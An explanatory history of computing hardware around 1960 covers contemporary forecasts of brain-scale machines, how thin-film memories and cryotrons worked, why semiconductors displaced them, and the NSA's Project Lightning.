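# Computing hardware trends and what machines they make feasible: from thin films and cryogenic devices to today's chips

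## What did computing experts around 1960 expect hardware to make possible?

Computing hardware consists of the physical devices that do arithmetic or store numbers and instructions. Their speed, size and price determine which programs finish in a useful time and who can pay to run them. Engineers have changed the kinds of devices they use several times since the automatic calculators of the 1940s, usually to make computers faster.

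Around 1960, many computing experts expected another change in hardware soon. Laboratories were developing thin films, which are layers of material, typically a micrometre thick or less, deposited on a surface. They were also developing cryogenic devices, which work only at very low temperatures, usually near 4 kelvin, the temperature of liquid helium. Both offered a way to make hundreds or thousands of parts in one operation, whereas existing factories assembled circuits piece by piece and joined them with individual wires. If such parts became fast, small and cheap enough, hardware might no longer limit what people could build. The strongest version of this idea is that hardware will permit nearly any conceivable system.

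### Switches, memory and speed

A digital computer consists of switches and a memory. In each switch, one electrical signal controls whether another can pass. Two switches in a row let current through only when both are on, which gives the logical operation AND. Placing them side by side gives OR, because current passes when either is on. Enough of these combinations can add two numbers. The memory holds bits, each a one or a zero, in fixed-length groups called words. To run a program, the machine takes an instruction from memory, fetches the numbers the instruction refers to, sends them through the switches and stores the result.

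The clock rate is the number of steps a processor takes per second. The unit is now the hertz, but around 1960 people wrote "cycles", so a one-megacycle machine took a million steps a second. Memory cycle time is the time a memory needs to read or write one word and be ready for the next. Getting ready took time because reading a word from the usual memory of the period erased it, so the machine had to write it back.

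The UNIVAC 1107, a large computer that Sperry Rand announced in 1962, had a main memory of 16,384 words and a small, faster thin-film store of 128 words. The Computer History Museum's *1962* entry on thin-film memory gives cycle times of 4 microseconds (millionths of a second) for the main memory and 600 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) for the film store. At those speeds, the main memory could supply at most 250,000 words a second, and the film store about 1.7 million. Fast switches do little to speed up a computer when a slow memory holds it back. For comparison, an advertisement in the trade magazine Computers and Automation (1961) credited the Bendix G-20 computer with 83,000 additions a second, or one every 12 microseconds.

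The earliest automatic machines used relays, in which an electromagnet pulls a metal contact shut. Vacuum tubes, which control a stream of electrons and have no moving parts, replaced them. At a conference in late 1962, Howard Campaigne, who worked on computing for the US Department of Defense, roughly estimated that this change multiplied capacity by 2,000 and cost by ten, making each computation 200 times cheaper. By his estimate, magnetic cores, small rings that each store a bit in the direction of their magnetisation, then doubled the cost of a machine and made it about ten times as effective. Transistors, which switch current inside a solid piece of semiconductor, again raised both cost and capacity. Campaigne thought thin films would bring the next large step.

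### The search for faster parts

Campaigne wanted faster machines because speed was the cheapest way to add capacity. Very few tasks need an answer within a nanosecond, but a machine that runs twice as fast does almost twice the work. Running several machines side by side also added capacity, but up to then it had cost much more. Campaigne expected diminishing returns from speed eventually but saw no sign of them yet.

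Around 1960, several kinds of component were competing for use in computers. Thin magnetic films, made by plating or evaporation, served the same purpose as magnetic cores but switched faster because they were so thin. The cryotron used a superconductor, a material that loses all electrical resistance below a critical temperature. Its inventor, Dudley Buck, described it in *The Cryotron* as a straight wire about an inch long inside a control winding. Current in the winding creates a magnetic field that destroys the wire's superconductivity, so a small current can control a larger one. The phase-locked oscillator was a circuit that oscillated at a fraction of a driving signal's frequency, such as half. It could do so in either of two phases, which represented one and zero. The Esaki diode, or tunnel diode, was a very fast semiconductor device, though Campaigne said it had limitations of its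 own. Meanwhile, ordinary transistors were getting faster every month and had reached 200 megacycles.

Campaigne reported that engineers could already demonstrate a thin-film memory of a thousand words with a cycle time of 100 nanoseconds, and were confident of reaching 35. He saw "little promise" of going beyond that without completely new techniques, because the circuits would have to be compact, powerful and cool at the same time. Signal speed also set a limit. If every part of a machine must receive the result of one step before the next begins, a machine one foot across cannot exceed a thousand megacycles, because a signal travels at most about one foot in a nanosecond. Real conductors would limit it to little more than half that rate. Smaller machines could run faster, and Campaigne mentioned a plan by Shoulders, at the Stanford Research Institute, for a "computer in a bottle". He added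 that Shoulders might turn out to be the Babbage of the twentieth century, referring to the Victorian inventor who never finished his calculating engine.

Customers could also expect slower hardware than the fastest laboratory devices. Campaigne compared computers with cars, noting that a special car could exceed 200 miles an hour while useful traffic moved at 40. By that ratio, a memory that took 35 nanoseconds in the laboratory would take about 175 nanoseconds in a machine for sale.

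Even so, he expected a machine with a 35-nanosecond memory and comparably fast switches to do a man-year of work each second. It would compute ten million times as fast as a person, while the computers of the day were ten thousand times as fast. The two figures agree, since a working year of 2,000 hours has about seven million seconds. But he also asked how anybody would keep such a machine busy. A disc store took a tenth of a second to reach the right place, during which the new memory could have completed almost three million cycles. A tape unit took five thousandths of a second to start. These slow attachments were also becoming more expensive than the computer. A reasonable small machine cost about $60,000, and the two tape units it needed for sorting cost $80,000.

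### Three readings of one claim

Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and the mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good both made bold forecasts about machines on the scale of the brain. But neither they nor Campaigne said that hardware would permit nearly any conceivable system. Much of what these people disputed depends on which version of that claim is meant.

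Calling a machine possible can mean that manufacturers will be able to make enough parts, small and fast enough, for whatever machine a designer draws. It can also mean that somebody will be able to afford the machine, or that the machine, once built, will do what its builders want. Someone may accept any one of these claims and reject the other two. Device measurements are evidence about whether the parts can be made, and prices are evidence about whether anyone can afford the machine, but only working programs can show whether it does its job.

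### Can the parts be made?

In 1954 J. H. Troll wrote that a machine with as many components as the human brain would be too big for the Empire State Building. Armer called this "false extrapolation" in *Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines*, which RAND issued in 1960 and which was republished in 1963. He replied that evaporated films could fit as many logic elements as a brain has into one cubic foot. The building encloses roughly 37 million cubic feet, so their estimates of the machine's size differed by at least that factor.

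Armer's cubic foot was a demanding target. Writers of the period usually put the number of nerve cells in the brain at ten billion. Fitting that many elements into a cubic foot leaves each one a cube about 0.14 millimetres on a side, including its wiring. The densest superconducting memories that engineers described in 1962 held around 10,000 bits per square inch. At that density, ten billion bits would fill about 7,000 sheets, each a foot square. To fit in the cubic foot, each sheet could be only about 0.04 millimetres thick, less than half the thickness of ordinary paper, with no room for connections between sheets. A nerve cell also does more than store one bit. Still, manufacturing progress might close a shortfall of this size, and Troll's objection depended on nobody making parts much smaller.

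Rex Rice (1959), in *Computers of the Future*, a paper from IBM's research laboratory, sketched a factory that would print computer parts. A conveyor would carry sheets of backing material through a row of presses, each printing one pattern of connections, insulation or active material, to produce a complete arithmetic unit or block of memory. An automatic machine would make the printing plates from equations. Rice was cautious about how soon this might happen. He used the drawing to illustrate a trend rather than a particular technique, and he expected that until full automation arrived, factories would still have to make the active elements separately and use machines to test and insert them.

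Fourteen months later IBM had a small working example. The February 1961 cover of Computers and Automation showed a memory plane the size of a large postage stamp, with 135 cryotrons in a sandwich of 19 layers. The equipment evaporated the materials in a vacuum through 17 perforated metal masks, which it changed automatically, and IBM had duplicated the plane many times. This was good evidence that one process could make many working devices at once. But the plane stored only 40 bits, using 120 cryotrons to hold them, ten to access them and five to pass bits to other planes. Matching the UNIVAC 1107's main memory of nearly 590,000 bits would have taken close to 15,000 such planes.

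### Can anyone afford the machine?

Good's 1962 essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, went further than the other forecasts here and included estimates of cost and date. He thought the main problem was perhaps to build or program a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He reasoned that a lizard is handicapped mainly by its small brain, so one could then probably build a machine with the latent intelligence of a human baby at many times the expense. A baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was constructed and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. At that point there would "unquestionably be an explosive development in science", by which Good meant far faster progress than any science had ever seen. His guess for the date was 1978.

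Luke Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of research, transcribes Good's cost estimate as 10 to the power 8.7 ± 1.0 dollars. That is about $500 million, with a range from $50 million to $5 billion. Good put the cost so high because the cerebral cortex has some ten billion neurons, each with perhaps a hundred dendrites, the branches through which it receives signals. He added that he might have overestimated, because future electronic components would work about a million times as fast as a neuron. One fast component could then replace many slow ones by doing their tasks one after another, but only if the machine could divide the brain's work this way, which nobody had shown.

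Two years later, an estimate in the business magazine *Fortune* suggested the opposite. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, reported that duplicating all the brain's cells and connections would cost more than $1 quintillion (a billion billion dollars), even at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection. That total is inconsistent with the article's own description of the brain. Ten billion cells would cost $500 million. At the article's average of 100 connections per cell, there would be a trillion connections, costing $10 billion. The total is about $10.5 billion, lower than the printed figure by a factor of nearly a hundred million. Connecting every cell to every other cell would cost about a quintillion dollars, but brains are not connected that way.

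With the sum corrected, the pessimistic estimate is about twice the top of Good's range. Good's central figure of $500 million also works out at 5 cents per neuron, the price that *Fortune* called "ludicrously low". Neither estimate is a good guide to what a brain-sized machine would really have cost, since both rest on prices that no manufacturer was offering. They do show that the cost depended almost entirely on the price of a connection, which film-depositing factories were meant to lower.

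In 1960 Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wrote that within twenty years machines would be technologically capable of doing "any work that a man can do". People often quote this forecast without the economic argument that followed, which Muehlhauser restores. Simon expected firms to automate the tasks in which machines had the greatest relative advantage, while people kept the jobs that called for flexible handling of rough surroundings, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service. On this view, a person could keep a job that an affordable machine was able to do, if the person did it more cheaply.

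### Will the machine do what its builders want?

In his foreword to the proceedings of the 1959 conference where Rice spoke, the conference chairman, Frank Heart, gave two examples of what people wanted from computers. One was to study and copy biological systems, including by modeling groups of neurons. The other was what he called the library problem. A researcher starting a project would ask the local library's computer and receive a graded synthesis of all human experience on the subject, and a lawyer would get every relevant case in order of relevance. Faster memory would help, but someone would still have to work out how to write a program that judges relevance, and Heart himself blamed the "inadequacies of our present retrieval techniques".

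Good (1959) wrote that many scientists had begun to suspect that robots might be feasible, mainly because electronics offered a very rapid and reliable way of handling information, and less because anyone had programmed a computer to do much that came close to thinking. He relied less on hardware in the 1962 essay, where he gave programming the larger share of the credit for recent progress. He allowed that machines might hit a ceiling and prove "merely fantastically useful" for information retrieval and similar work, but he thought it more likely than not that no such ceiling existed.

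Armer, who had done most to defend the idea of a brain in a cubic foot, called his own interest in speed "very minor". Campaigne had spoken almost entirely about faster parts in 1962, but he reached a similar position in *Time Is*, a 1964 talk on machines that might show intelligence. He listed speed among the things an experimenter would like, but observed that no conceivable speed would exhaust the game of chess and concluded that "speed by itself will not do much; it will take software". He thought the exchange of information between person and machine most needed improvement.

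In the same talk, Campaigne illustrated his reason with a problem that has six unknown quantities, each with forty possible values. A blind search faces forty to the sixth power combinations, about four billion. If the searcher finds an intermediate goal that settles three of the quantities before the other three, each half has 64,000 combinations. The whole search then takes 128,000 trials, a reduction by a factor of 32,000. By Campaigne's earlier estimate, the entire step from relays to vacuum tubes had brought a factor of 2,000. The comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of software because, as he admitted, not every problem has such an intermediate goal.

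Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote a checkers program that regularly beat him. He told Burck that it won through perfect memory, accuracy and great speed, which let it complete in seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years. Hardware therefore mattered a lot once someone had found a method, but Samuel had to supply the method. Even the fastest computer could not search all the possible lines of play, so he wrote one routine that stored past positions and their outcomes and another that improved how the program appraised a position. He liked to say that the computer's limitations lay in man and not in the machine, because people would need more understanding to instruct a machine in being intelligent than the machine itself would show.

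The optimists did not really dispute this. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell expected a program that would let a machine do practically everything a human brain can, and Marvin Minsky of MIT predicted that in thirty years computers would in many ways be smarter than people. Minsky granted that it would take very smart people working very long hours. The optimists disagreed with Samuel about how soon such people would understand thinking well enough to program it, and building faster switches could not resolve that question.

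Hardware might matter more if nobody knew how to write down the rules of thinking and engineers instead built a large network of artificial neurons and trained it. Good suggested in 1962 that a machine might need a structure like the brain's, with many parts working at once, and that it would be taught much as a baby is, by demonstration and by positive and negative reinforcement. By 1966, he thought that the first machine to surpass human intellect would most likely contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" (Good, 1966). Samuel accepted that a machine as complex as the brain might be an exception to his rule, since it could act independently of its makers. He doubted that anyone would build one, because too little was known about how the brain's cells connect. He thought a reasonable copy was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night.

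## How did thin-film memories work, and what became of them?

When Campaigne spoke in late 1962, Sperry Rand's UNIVAC division was already selling a computer with a thin-film memory. According to the Computer History Museum, the company had developed it under a contract with the National Security Agency, the US government's codebreaking service. In *Growing Up With Computers at NSA*, Eachus, Hagedorn and colleagues also credit the agency with research on cryotrons and, under the name Lightning, on very fast circuits.

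Engineers hoped thin films would replace magnetic cores as the standard computer memory, because factories had to form and test each ring-shaped core separately and then thread wires through it.

### How one spot stores a bit

Each element is a spot of nickel-iron alloy. In the UNIVAC memory it was a few millionths of an inch thick, or around a tenth of a micrometre. Manufacturers deposit the alloy on glass or metal in a magnetic field, which gives the film a preferred axis of magnetisation, called the easy axis. With no outside field, the spot's magnetisation points in one of the two directions along this axis. One direction represents a 1 and the other a 0, and the spot holds its state without power.

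In a sufficiently thin film, the magnetisation of a whole spot can turn all at once, like a compass needle. Engineers call this coherent rotation, and it takes a few nanoseconds. A ferrite core switches more slowly because small regions magnetised in the new direction have to appear and then grow as their boundaries move through the material.

Three sets of flat conductors, separated by insulation, give access to the spots. A word line runs parallel to the easy axis, over all the spots of one word. Current in it produces a magnetic field perpendicular to that axis. The digit lines and sense lines run perpendicular to the word lines, and each crosses the same bit position in every word. Current in a digit line produces a field along the easy axis.

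To read a word, the memory sends a pulse down its word line. The pulse's magnetic field turns the magnetisation of every spot in that word away from the easy axis. As each spot turns, it induces a brief voltage in its sense line, positive or negative depending on which way the spot was pointing. Reading destroys the stored bit, so the memory writes it back before the word pulse ends by sending a small current down each digit line, in one direction for a one and in the other for a zero. This current tips the magnetisation towards one end of the easy axis, and when the word pulse stops, the spot turns the rest of the way to that end. Writing new data works the same way, except that the digit currents carry the new word.

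Each digit current also passes over the spots of all the other words, which must keep their bits. The current alone is too weak to reverse these spots, but UNIVAC's engineers found that a stray field from a neighbouring word line could combine with it. If the stray field reached 5 to 10 percent of what was needed to turn a spot fully crosswise, many thousands of digit pulses could erase a stored bit. The engineers confined the field by placing each word line very close to the conductor that carried its current back.

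### The UNIVAC model of 1962

At the conference where Campaigne spoke, two of these engineers announced that "a revolution in computer memories is now underway". They admitted that practical film memories had until then been like a mirage that receded as people approached. Early that year they had finished a test model that held 512 words of 32 bits and could read and rewrite a word in 250 nanoseconds. From its performance they concluded that a memory of 4,096 words of 50 bits could run at 200 nanoseconds.

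Only 16 of the model's 512 words had working drive circuits. The builders carefully simulated the electrical load of the missing circuits, so the model was a fair test of the circuits. It was a much weaker test of the films, because it used only 512 of the 16,384 spots, and the hard part of making films was getting thousands of spots to behave alike.

The larger memory would have much longer wires. At 20 spots to the inch, the 4,096 spots along one digit line take up 17 feet, and connections between planes bring the line to about 20 feet. A signal travels along it at a little over a third of the speed of light and takes 50 to 60 nanoseconds to reach the end, which is at least a quarter of the planned 200-nanosecond cycle. Smaller spots would shorten the line but also weaken the signal. The engineers instead proposed splitting each digit line into two to four parallel sections. This would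 cut the delay to between 13 and 30 nanoseconds, but the driver would have to supply two to four times as much current. They also worked out how to split a sense line into eight sections, which reduces the delay to an eighth and halves the signal voltage.

The signal was only 1 to 10 millivolts. The changing word current disturbed both conductors of a sense line equally, and this shared noise could be more than 1,000 times as large as the signal. The amplifier passed both conductors through magnetic cores that blocked the voltage common to the two conductors and let the difference through. This reduced the shared noise by a factor of at least 1,000, which in a bad case left it roughly as large as the signal. The digit current also caused noise, about ten times the signal, but the cores could not block it because it appeared as a difference between the conductors. Instead, the engineers switched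 on the last part of the amplifier only when a signal was due, and allowed about 50 nanoseconds for recovery after a digit pulse.

A spot that turned in five nanoseconds therefore accounted for very little of a 250-nanosecond cycle. Engineers from RCA, who were improving ferrite memories, presented a calculation at the same conference that shows how little a faster spot would help. They had drilled microscopic holes in ferrite wafers with an electron beam and used the material around the holes to store bits. They calculated the cycle time as

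*T* = 2*t*<sub>s</sub> + *t*<sub>t</sub> + *t*<sub>g</sub> + *t*<sub>a</sub> + *t*<sub>n</sub>

where *t*<sub>s</sub> is the switching time of the element, *t*<sub>t</sub> the travel time along the wires, *t*<sub>g</sub> the amplification time, *t*<sub>a</sub> the time to select an address and *t*<sub>n</sub> a delay before reading. For 1,000 words, using a smaller wafer that they were still designing, the terms are 60, 16, 10, 30 and 30 nanoseconds, or 146 in all. If film spots that switch in five nanoseconds replaced the ferrite and everything else stayed the same, the total would be 96 nanoseconds. Switching six times as fast would shorten the cycle by only about a third. Even that is generous to the films, because RCA's wafers gave signals of 55 to 85 thousandths of a volt, which are much easier to detect.

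### The machines that used film memory

The UNIVAC 1107 had the first commercially available thin-film memory. Buyers in December 1960 had to wait 18 months to two years for delivery, according to Electronic Design's *Thin-Film Memory Commercially Available* (2000), a reprint of the original news item. The film memory was used for arithmetic and index registers, input and output control, and some auxiliary storage, according to the machine's manual (Univac, 1961). Programs and most data remained in ferrite cores. Univac sold 36 systems, according to the IT History Society's *UNIVAC 1107* (2015).

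The film store held 128 words of 36 bits, or 4,608 bits. A surviving unit at The Henry Ford, a museum in Michigan, measures 24 by 28 by 5.25 inches (*Film Buffer Memory Used on the Sperry Rand UNIVAC 1107 Computer, 1962*), so it stored about 1.3 bits per cubic inch. Laboratory films of the time had 200 to 900 spots per square inch, so most of the unit's volume must have held other parts, such as wiring, circuits and supports.

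Other film memories were larger or faster:

| Memory | Date | Capacity | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FX-1, a computer at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory | 1962 | 256 words of 13 bits | 370 ns cycle |
| UNIVAC 1107 registers | 1962 | 128 words of 36 bits | 600 ns cycle |
| UNIVAC's ADD aerospace computer | 1962 | 6,912 words of 24 bits | 3,000 ns cycle |
| IBM main-memory design | 1965 | 8,192 words of 72 bits | 120 ns cycle |
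| IBM System/360 Model 95 | 1968 | over a million bytes | 67 ns access |

The ADD memory was slower than a good core memory, but most of it could be read without erasing the bits. Thin films in general were fast and resisted radiation, so some military computers used them even though the technology was short-lived, according to the Computer History Museum's *Thin film memory*.

IBM's design was much faster than UNIVAC's. Q. W. Simkins of IBM described it in the proceedings of a 1965 conference published by AFIPS (1967), the American federation of computing societies. It held 589,824 bits, the same as the basic core memory of the UNIVAC 1107, but its cycle was 33 times shorter. IBM used several of the methods that UNIVAC had tried. It split the noise between matched pairs of lines so that it cancelled, and put the sense amplifier at the opposite end of the array from the digit driver, where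 the driver's noise was weaker. The signal was still only four thousandths of a volt and lasted five nanoseconds.

This memory and its circuits took up about 11.6 cubic feet, which gives a density of 51,000 bits per cubic foot. The brain in a cubic foot that Armer described, with ten billion elements, would have needed about 200,000 times that density.

### Why films lost

Core memories improved while film engineers were solving these problems. The 1107's core memory of 1962 had a cycle of 4 microseconds. In 1965, Simkins wrote that the main memories of high-performance systems took between 500 nanoseconds and 1 microsecond. These memories were approaching the speed that had set the 1107's film store apart, and they held far more.

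Films also failed to become cheap quickly enough. In 1962 the UNIVAC engineers thought that mass production might bring the cost down to a tenth of a cent per bit, though they noted that nobody had yet proved this in volume. At that price, the bits of the 1107's main memory would have cost about $590. Three years later, in a panel discussion published by AFIPS, the computer consultant L. C. Hobbs still described a tenth of a cent per bit for large electronic stores as a possibility. He also estimated that even a free processor and internal memory would cut the cost of a typical system by less than half, since printers, tape units and other mechanical equipment would cost as much as before.

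Because a film factory made many bits in one operation, it had to accept or reject a whole plate, whereas a core factory could throw away a single bad ring before wiring it. IBM's plates were three inches square and carried 4,128 bits, and IBM kept a plate only if every bit passed the test. If faults are independent, a factory with one bad bit in a thousand would get a perfect plate less than 2 percent of the time. To pass half its plates, it would need fewer than one bad bit in about 6,000.

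A film memory also needed many semiconductors. In a core memory, each core responds only when currents in two wires arrive together, so a few drivers can select one core among thousands. Films were not uniform enough to use this method at full speed, so designers gave each word its own line. UNIVAC's planned 4,096-word memory needed 4,096 diodes, one per word. IBM put four words on each line to save components but still used a transistor for every line. As semiconductors got cheaper, so did film memories, but it also became cheaper to store bits directly in semiconductors.

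In 1960 that alternative was far too expensive. Texas Instruments sold its first integrated circuit, a flip-flop that held one bit, for $450, according to the Computer History Museum's *1958* entry on early integrated circuits. Enough of them to replace the 1107's film store would have cost more than $2 million. In 1968 IBM announced that customers had accepted two Model 95 computers with a million bytes of film memory. The Model 95 also contained IBM's first memory made of integrated circuits, each holding 16 bits. Two years later Intel began selling the 1103, a 1,024-bit chip that could compete with cores on price. IBM had built a factory near Burlington, Vermont, to make film memories. According to the Computer History Museum, IBM converted it to make chips once semiconductors were both faster and cheaper.

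Chips had the same problem with faults as film plates. At the 1965 panel, a speaker pointed out that even if 99 percent of devices worked, an array of 60,000 would practically never be perfect. But a chip a few millimetres across wasted much less material when it failed. Chip makers could also put selection circuits and amplifiers next to the bits, so the weak signal no longer had to cross feet of wire. They could then make the cells smaller and still detect the signal, and as cells kept shrinking in line with Moore's law, the cost of each bit fell.

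Unlike cores and films, semiconductor memory lost its contents when the power went off, and the 1103 also had to keep rewriting its bits because they leaked away. Most buyers accepted this in exchange for cheaper memory. The UNIVAC engineers had expected films to reach 5,000 to 10,000 bits per square inch and had hoped to make the access lines and the circuits on the same surface, but silicon manufacturers managed it first.

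### Shoulders's plan for a computer made of film

Around 1960, "thin film" also referred to circuits that a factory would build by evaporating materials in a vacuum. Kenneth Shoulders, who had worked with Buck at MIT, proposed making entire computers this way. His 1960 plan called for 100 billion active components in a cubic inch. That is ten times the number of nerve cells that writers of the period usually gave for the brain, in less than a thousandth of the volume Armer had suggested. Each component and its connections would fit in a cube about 5.5 micrometres on a side.

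Shoulders wanted to avoid semiconductors. His component was a microscopic vacuum tube in which a strong electric field pulls electrons out of a cold metal surface by quantum tunnelling, where they pass through a barrier they don't have enough energy to get over. He estimated that it would switch in a tenth of a nanosecond and work over a wide range of temperatures. It would also need very little current, which helps because tiny wires have high resistance. To make the components, he planned to draw a protective pattern on a film with an electron beam and etch away the unprotected parts. He expected to produce details a few hundred angstroms (a few hundredths of a micrometre) across.

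The proposal did not solve the problem of heat. If each component used only a millionth of a watt, 100 billion of them running together would produce 100 kilowatts inside one cubic inch. The components were also hard to make uniform. SRI's *microfabricated field emitter arrays* describes how researchers at the Linfield Research Institute obtained enormous current densities from single metal tips in the 1950s but could not get many tips to work together. Some tips emitted much more than others, and tips close together shielded each other from the electric field.

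Shoulders worked at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) from 1958 to 1968. The biography in his papers at Penn Libraries mentions experimental emitting devices, mass spectrometers, a high-vacuum system and, later, two designs for personal aircraft, but not a finished computer. His colleague Charles Spindt developed the emitters further, and SRI's *Spindt cold cathode for displays* dates his efficient version to 1973. In the 1990s the institute, by then called SRI International, reported to the US defence research agency that an array of emitters had produced five thousandths of an ampere for at least two hours, and that researchers had varied its current a billion times a second. SRI applied these electron sources to flat displays and compact atomic clocks, but they were still a long way from a computer with billions of switches.

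The manufacturing method outlasted the component. Chip makers also cover a surface with a protective pattern and etch away the exposed parts, and they use electron beams to draw the masks for those patterns. But they build the switches in a silicon crystal, which conducts much more predictably than a film freshly condensed on glass.

### Where thin films are used today

Chip factories adopted thin films as wiring. Texas Instruments had connected the parts of its first integrated circuits with loose wires, which was too awkward for mass production, and it shipped only a few dozen. Its rival Fairchild made the transistors and resistors inside the silicon and then deposited metal connections on top, as Electronic Design's *For Designers* (1961) described. Depositing films of metal and insulation is still a routine step in making chips. Engineers had wanted to build complete computers from films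 by evaporation and patterning, and these techniques instead helped make the chips that replaced film memories.

Disk drives also came to use magnetic films. In 1979 IBM drew on its experience with them to make thin-film read and write heads for the Model 3370, replacing heads made from solid ferrite. The disk surface later became a thin magnetic film too.

Magnetic random-access memory, or MRAM, is the closest modern relative of the film memories of 1962. Like them, it stores each bit in the direction of magnetisation of a small film and keeps it without power. Each cell has two magnetic layers separated by an extremely thin insulator. To read a bit, a transistor selects the cell and the chip measures its resistance, which is lower when the layers are magnetised in the same direction than when they are magnetised in opposite directions. Because the cell does not have to induce a brief voltage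 in a long wire, as the earlier films did, engineers can make it much smaller.

Freescale, an American chip company, began selling a four-megabit MRAM chip in 2006. Everspin, which took over the business, has since sold larger ones, and manufacturers such as Samsung and TSMC have built MRAM into other companies' processors. Customers use it mainly in industrial, aerospace and embedded equipment that has to keep data through a power failure. MRAM costs more per bit than ordinary semiconductor memory and has not replaced it as the main memory of computers.

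## How did the cryotron work, and why did it lose to the transistor?

Magnetic films could hold a computer's data, but most designers still relied on tubes or transistors for the arithmetic. The cryotron could do both jobs. In 1955 its inventor, Dudley Buck of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, estimated that a large computer made of cryotrons would fit in a cubic foot and run on half a watt, not counting the refrigerator and the input and output equipment.

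### How the switch works

Buck called the straight wire of his switch the gate and the coil of finer wire around it the control. He made the gate of tantalum, which becomes superconducting at 4.4 kelvin. Liquid helium boils at 4.2 kelvin, so the gate was only just cold enough, and a weak magnetic field could make it resistive. He wound the control from niobium, which stays superconducting up to about 8 kelvin and in much stronger fields. The control therefore stayed superconducting, and holding a current in it took no power. To show how completely resistance vanishes, Buck cited a lead ring at MIT that had carried several hundred amperes for more than a year with no observable change.

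A gate that had turned resistive had a resistance of only about a hundredth of an ohm. That would hardly matter in an ordinary circuit, but in a cryotron circuit the current always has another path with no resistance, so all of it moves there.

Two cryotrons can store a bit by holding a current in one of two parallel paths, left or right. Each path runs through one cryotron's gate and then through the other's control. Current in the left path creates a magnetic field that keeps the right gate resistive, so the current stays on the left. Current in the right path blocks the left gate in the same way. One path represents a one and the other a zero.

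To move the current from left to right, the circuit briefly switches on a third cryotron whose gate lies in the left path. Both paths now have resistance, so the current divides between them. Half the current is too weak to keep either original gate resistive, but the third gate keeps the left path resistive, so all the current shifts to the right path. It then makes the left gate resistive, and the third cryotron can switch off.

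This works only if the current through one gate is strong enough to control another cryotron. Buck defined the current gain as the magnetic field that a current produces in the control, divided by the field that the same current produces at the surface of the gate. His coil had 250 turns to the inch, which gave a calculated gain of about 7.

### Why Buck replaced wires with films

Buck tested the speed of his switches by connecting three of these storage circuits in a ring, with each one setting the next to its opposite. Because the number of circuits was odd, the ring kept switching. At best, each step took 167 microseconds. The core memory of the later UNIVAC 1107 could complete about 40 cycles in that time. Buck described the cryotron as somewhat faster than relays but "far slower than vacuum tubes and transistors".

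The speed depends on the circuit's inductance, *L*, and the gate's resistance, *R*. Inductance measures how strongly a circuit's magnetic field opposes a change in current. When a gate turns resistive, its resistance drives the current into the other path, but the inductance of the control windings slows the change, which takes a time of roughly *L*/*R*. Shortening the cryotron does not help, because both quantities shrink together. Making it thinner does. For a wound cryotron,

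*L*/*R* ≈ μ<sub>0</sub>*K*²*d*² / 16ρ

where *K* is the current gain, *d* the diameter of the gate wire, ρ the resistivity of its metal and μ<sub>0</sub> a constant that relates currents to magnetic fields. If the designer halves the diameter and winds the coil twice as tightly to keep the same gain, the switch becomes four times as fast.

Flat films allowed a much larger reduction. With Shoulders, Buck began making cryotrons from films of lead and tin separated by insulating oxide, as APS's *February 6, 1957* recounts. In the usual film design, a narrow control strip crosses a wider gate strip above a superconducting sheet called a ground plane. Superconductors keep magnetic fields out, so the ground plane confines the field of each strip to the thin insulation beneath it. A smaller field means less inductance, and a thin gate has more resistance. The current gain is the width of the gate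 divided by the width of the control, and

*L*/*R* ≈ μ<sub>0</sub>*K*²*ht* / ρ

where *h* is the thickness of the insulation and *t* the thickness of the gate. Buck's wire was about 0.23 millimetres across. Replacing it with a film half a micrometre thick, on insulation of the same thickness, would cut *L*/*R* by a factor of about 13,000 if the gain and resistivity stayed the same. That would bring 167 microseconds down to about 13 nanoseconds.

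Buck expected energy losses inside the superconductor to set an ultimate limit between 100 and 1,000 megacycles. The National Security Agency soon chose 1,000 megacycles as its target.

### Project Lightning

Snyder (1977), in *Influence of U.S. Cryptologic Organizations on the Digital Computer Industry*, repeats a story that the agency's director, General Ralph Canine, started Project Lightning at a cocktail party in July 1956. His planners were discussing how analysts always needed more computing than the engineers could supply. Canine lost patience and said, "Build me a thousand megacycle machine! I'll get the money!" Within days the project had a budget of $25 million for five years. President Eisenhower personally backed it, and contractors were at work by June 1957.

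To explain the purpose, Howard Campaigne told his colleagues at the agency that American codebreakers had sometimes succeeded because their opponents thought the necessary computing was impossible. The German Enigma cipher was the example he felt free to mention. In *Lightning*, Campaigne wrote that manufacturers could readily achieve one megacycle in production. Parts of some machines under construction would come near 50 megacycles, and existing components could not exceed 300, or perhaps 60 in a large assembly. Reaching the goal of 1,000 megacycles would need new techniques. He compared it to planning in 1925 to travel at 1,000 miles an hour, knowing nothing of jet engines or the sound barrier.

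Under the three-phase plan, the contractors would first look for physical effects that might be fast enough, then begin developing the best ones, and finally complete the experiments a designer would need before starting on a computer. IBM, Remington Rand Univac and RCA worked on the main problem. MIT followed up long shots, Philco worked on a special component, Ohio State University worked on a generator of very short pulses, and the University of Kansas invented an oscilloscope to display them.

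Measurement was an early obstacle, because ordinary oscilloscopes could not follow such fast signals. The contractors developed sampling oscilloscopes, which build up a picture of a repeating signal from many measurements, each taken at a single instant. These instruments still could not capture a pulse that occurred only once.

By the end of its first phase in December 1958, the project had found four possible ways to reach its goal. Phase-locked oscillators had simple parts, and engineers in Japan had already built a working computer on the same principle at lower frequencies. Thin magnetic films could do logic as well as store data. Campaigne expected them to fall somewhat short of 1,000 megacycles, but they worked at room temperature and might be cheap enough for designers to use many in parallel. Film cryotrons might reach the full speed and also be cheap to make. Transistors might become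 fast enough with improvements expected soon. Campaigne wrote that because the project already had three other approaches, it was leaving the transistor "to be explored by others".

Cryogenic technology received 85 percent of the funding when the second phase began, according to *Superconductivity at IBM* (Gallagher, Harris and Ketchen, 2012). According to *General and Special-Purpose Computers* (Hogan, 1986), a history written for the agency's research community, IBM concentrated on cryotrons, Univac on magnetic films and RCA on tunnel diodes, which were not among Campaigne's four. Hogan dates the project from 1958 to 1963, but Snyder writes that work started in 1957 and that support for IBM's cryogenic research ended in 1961.

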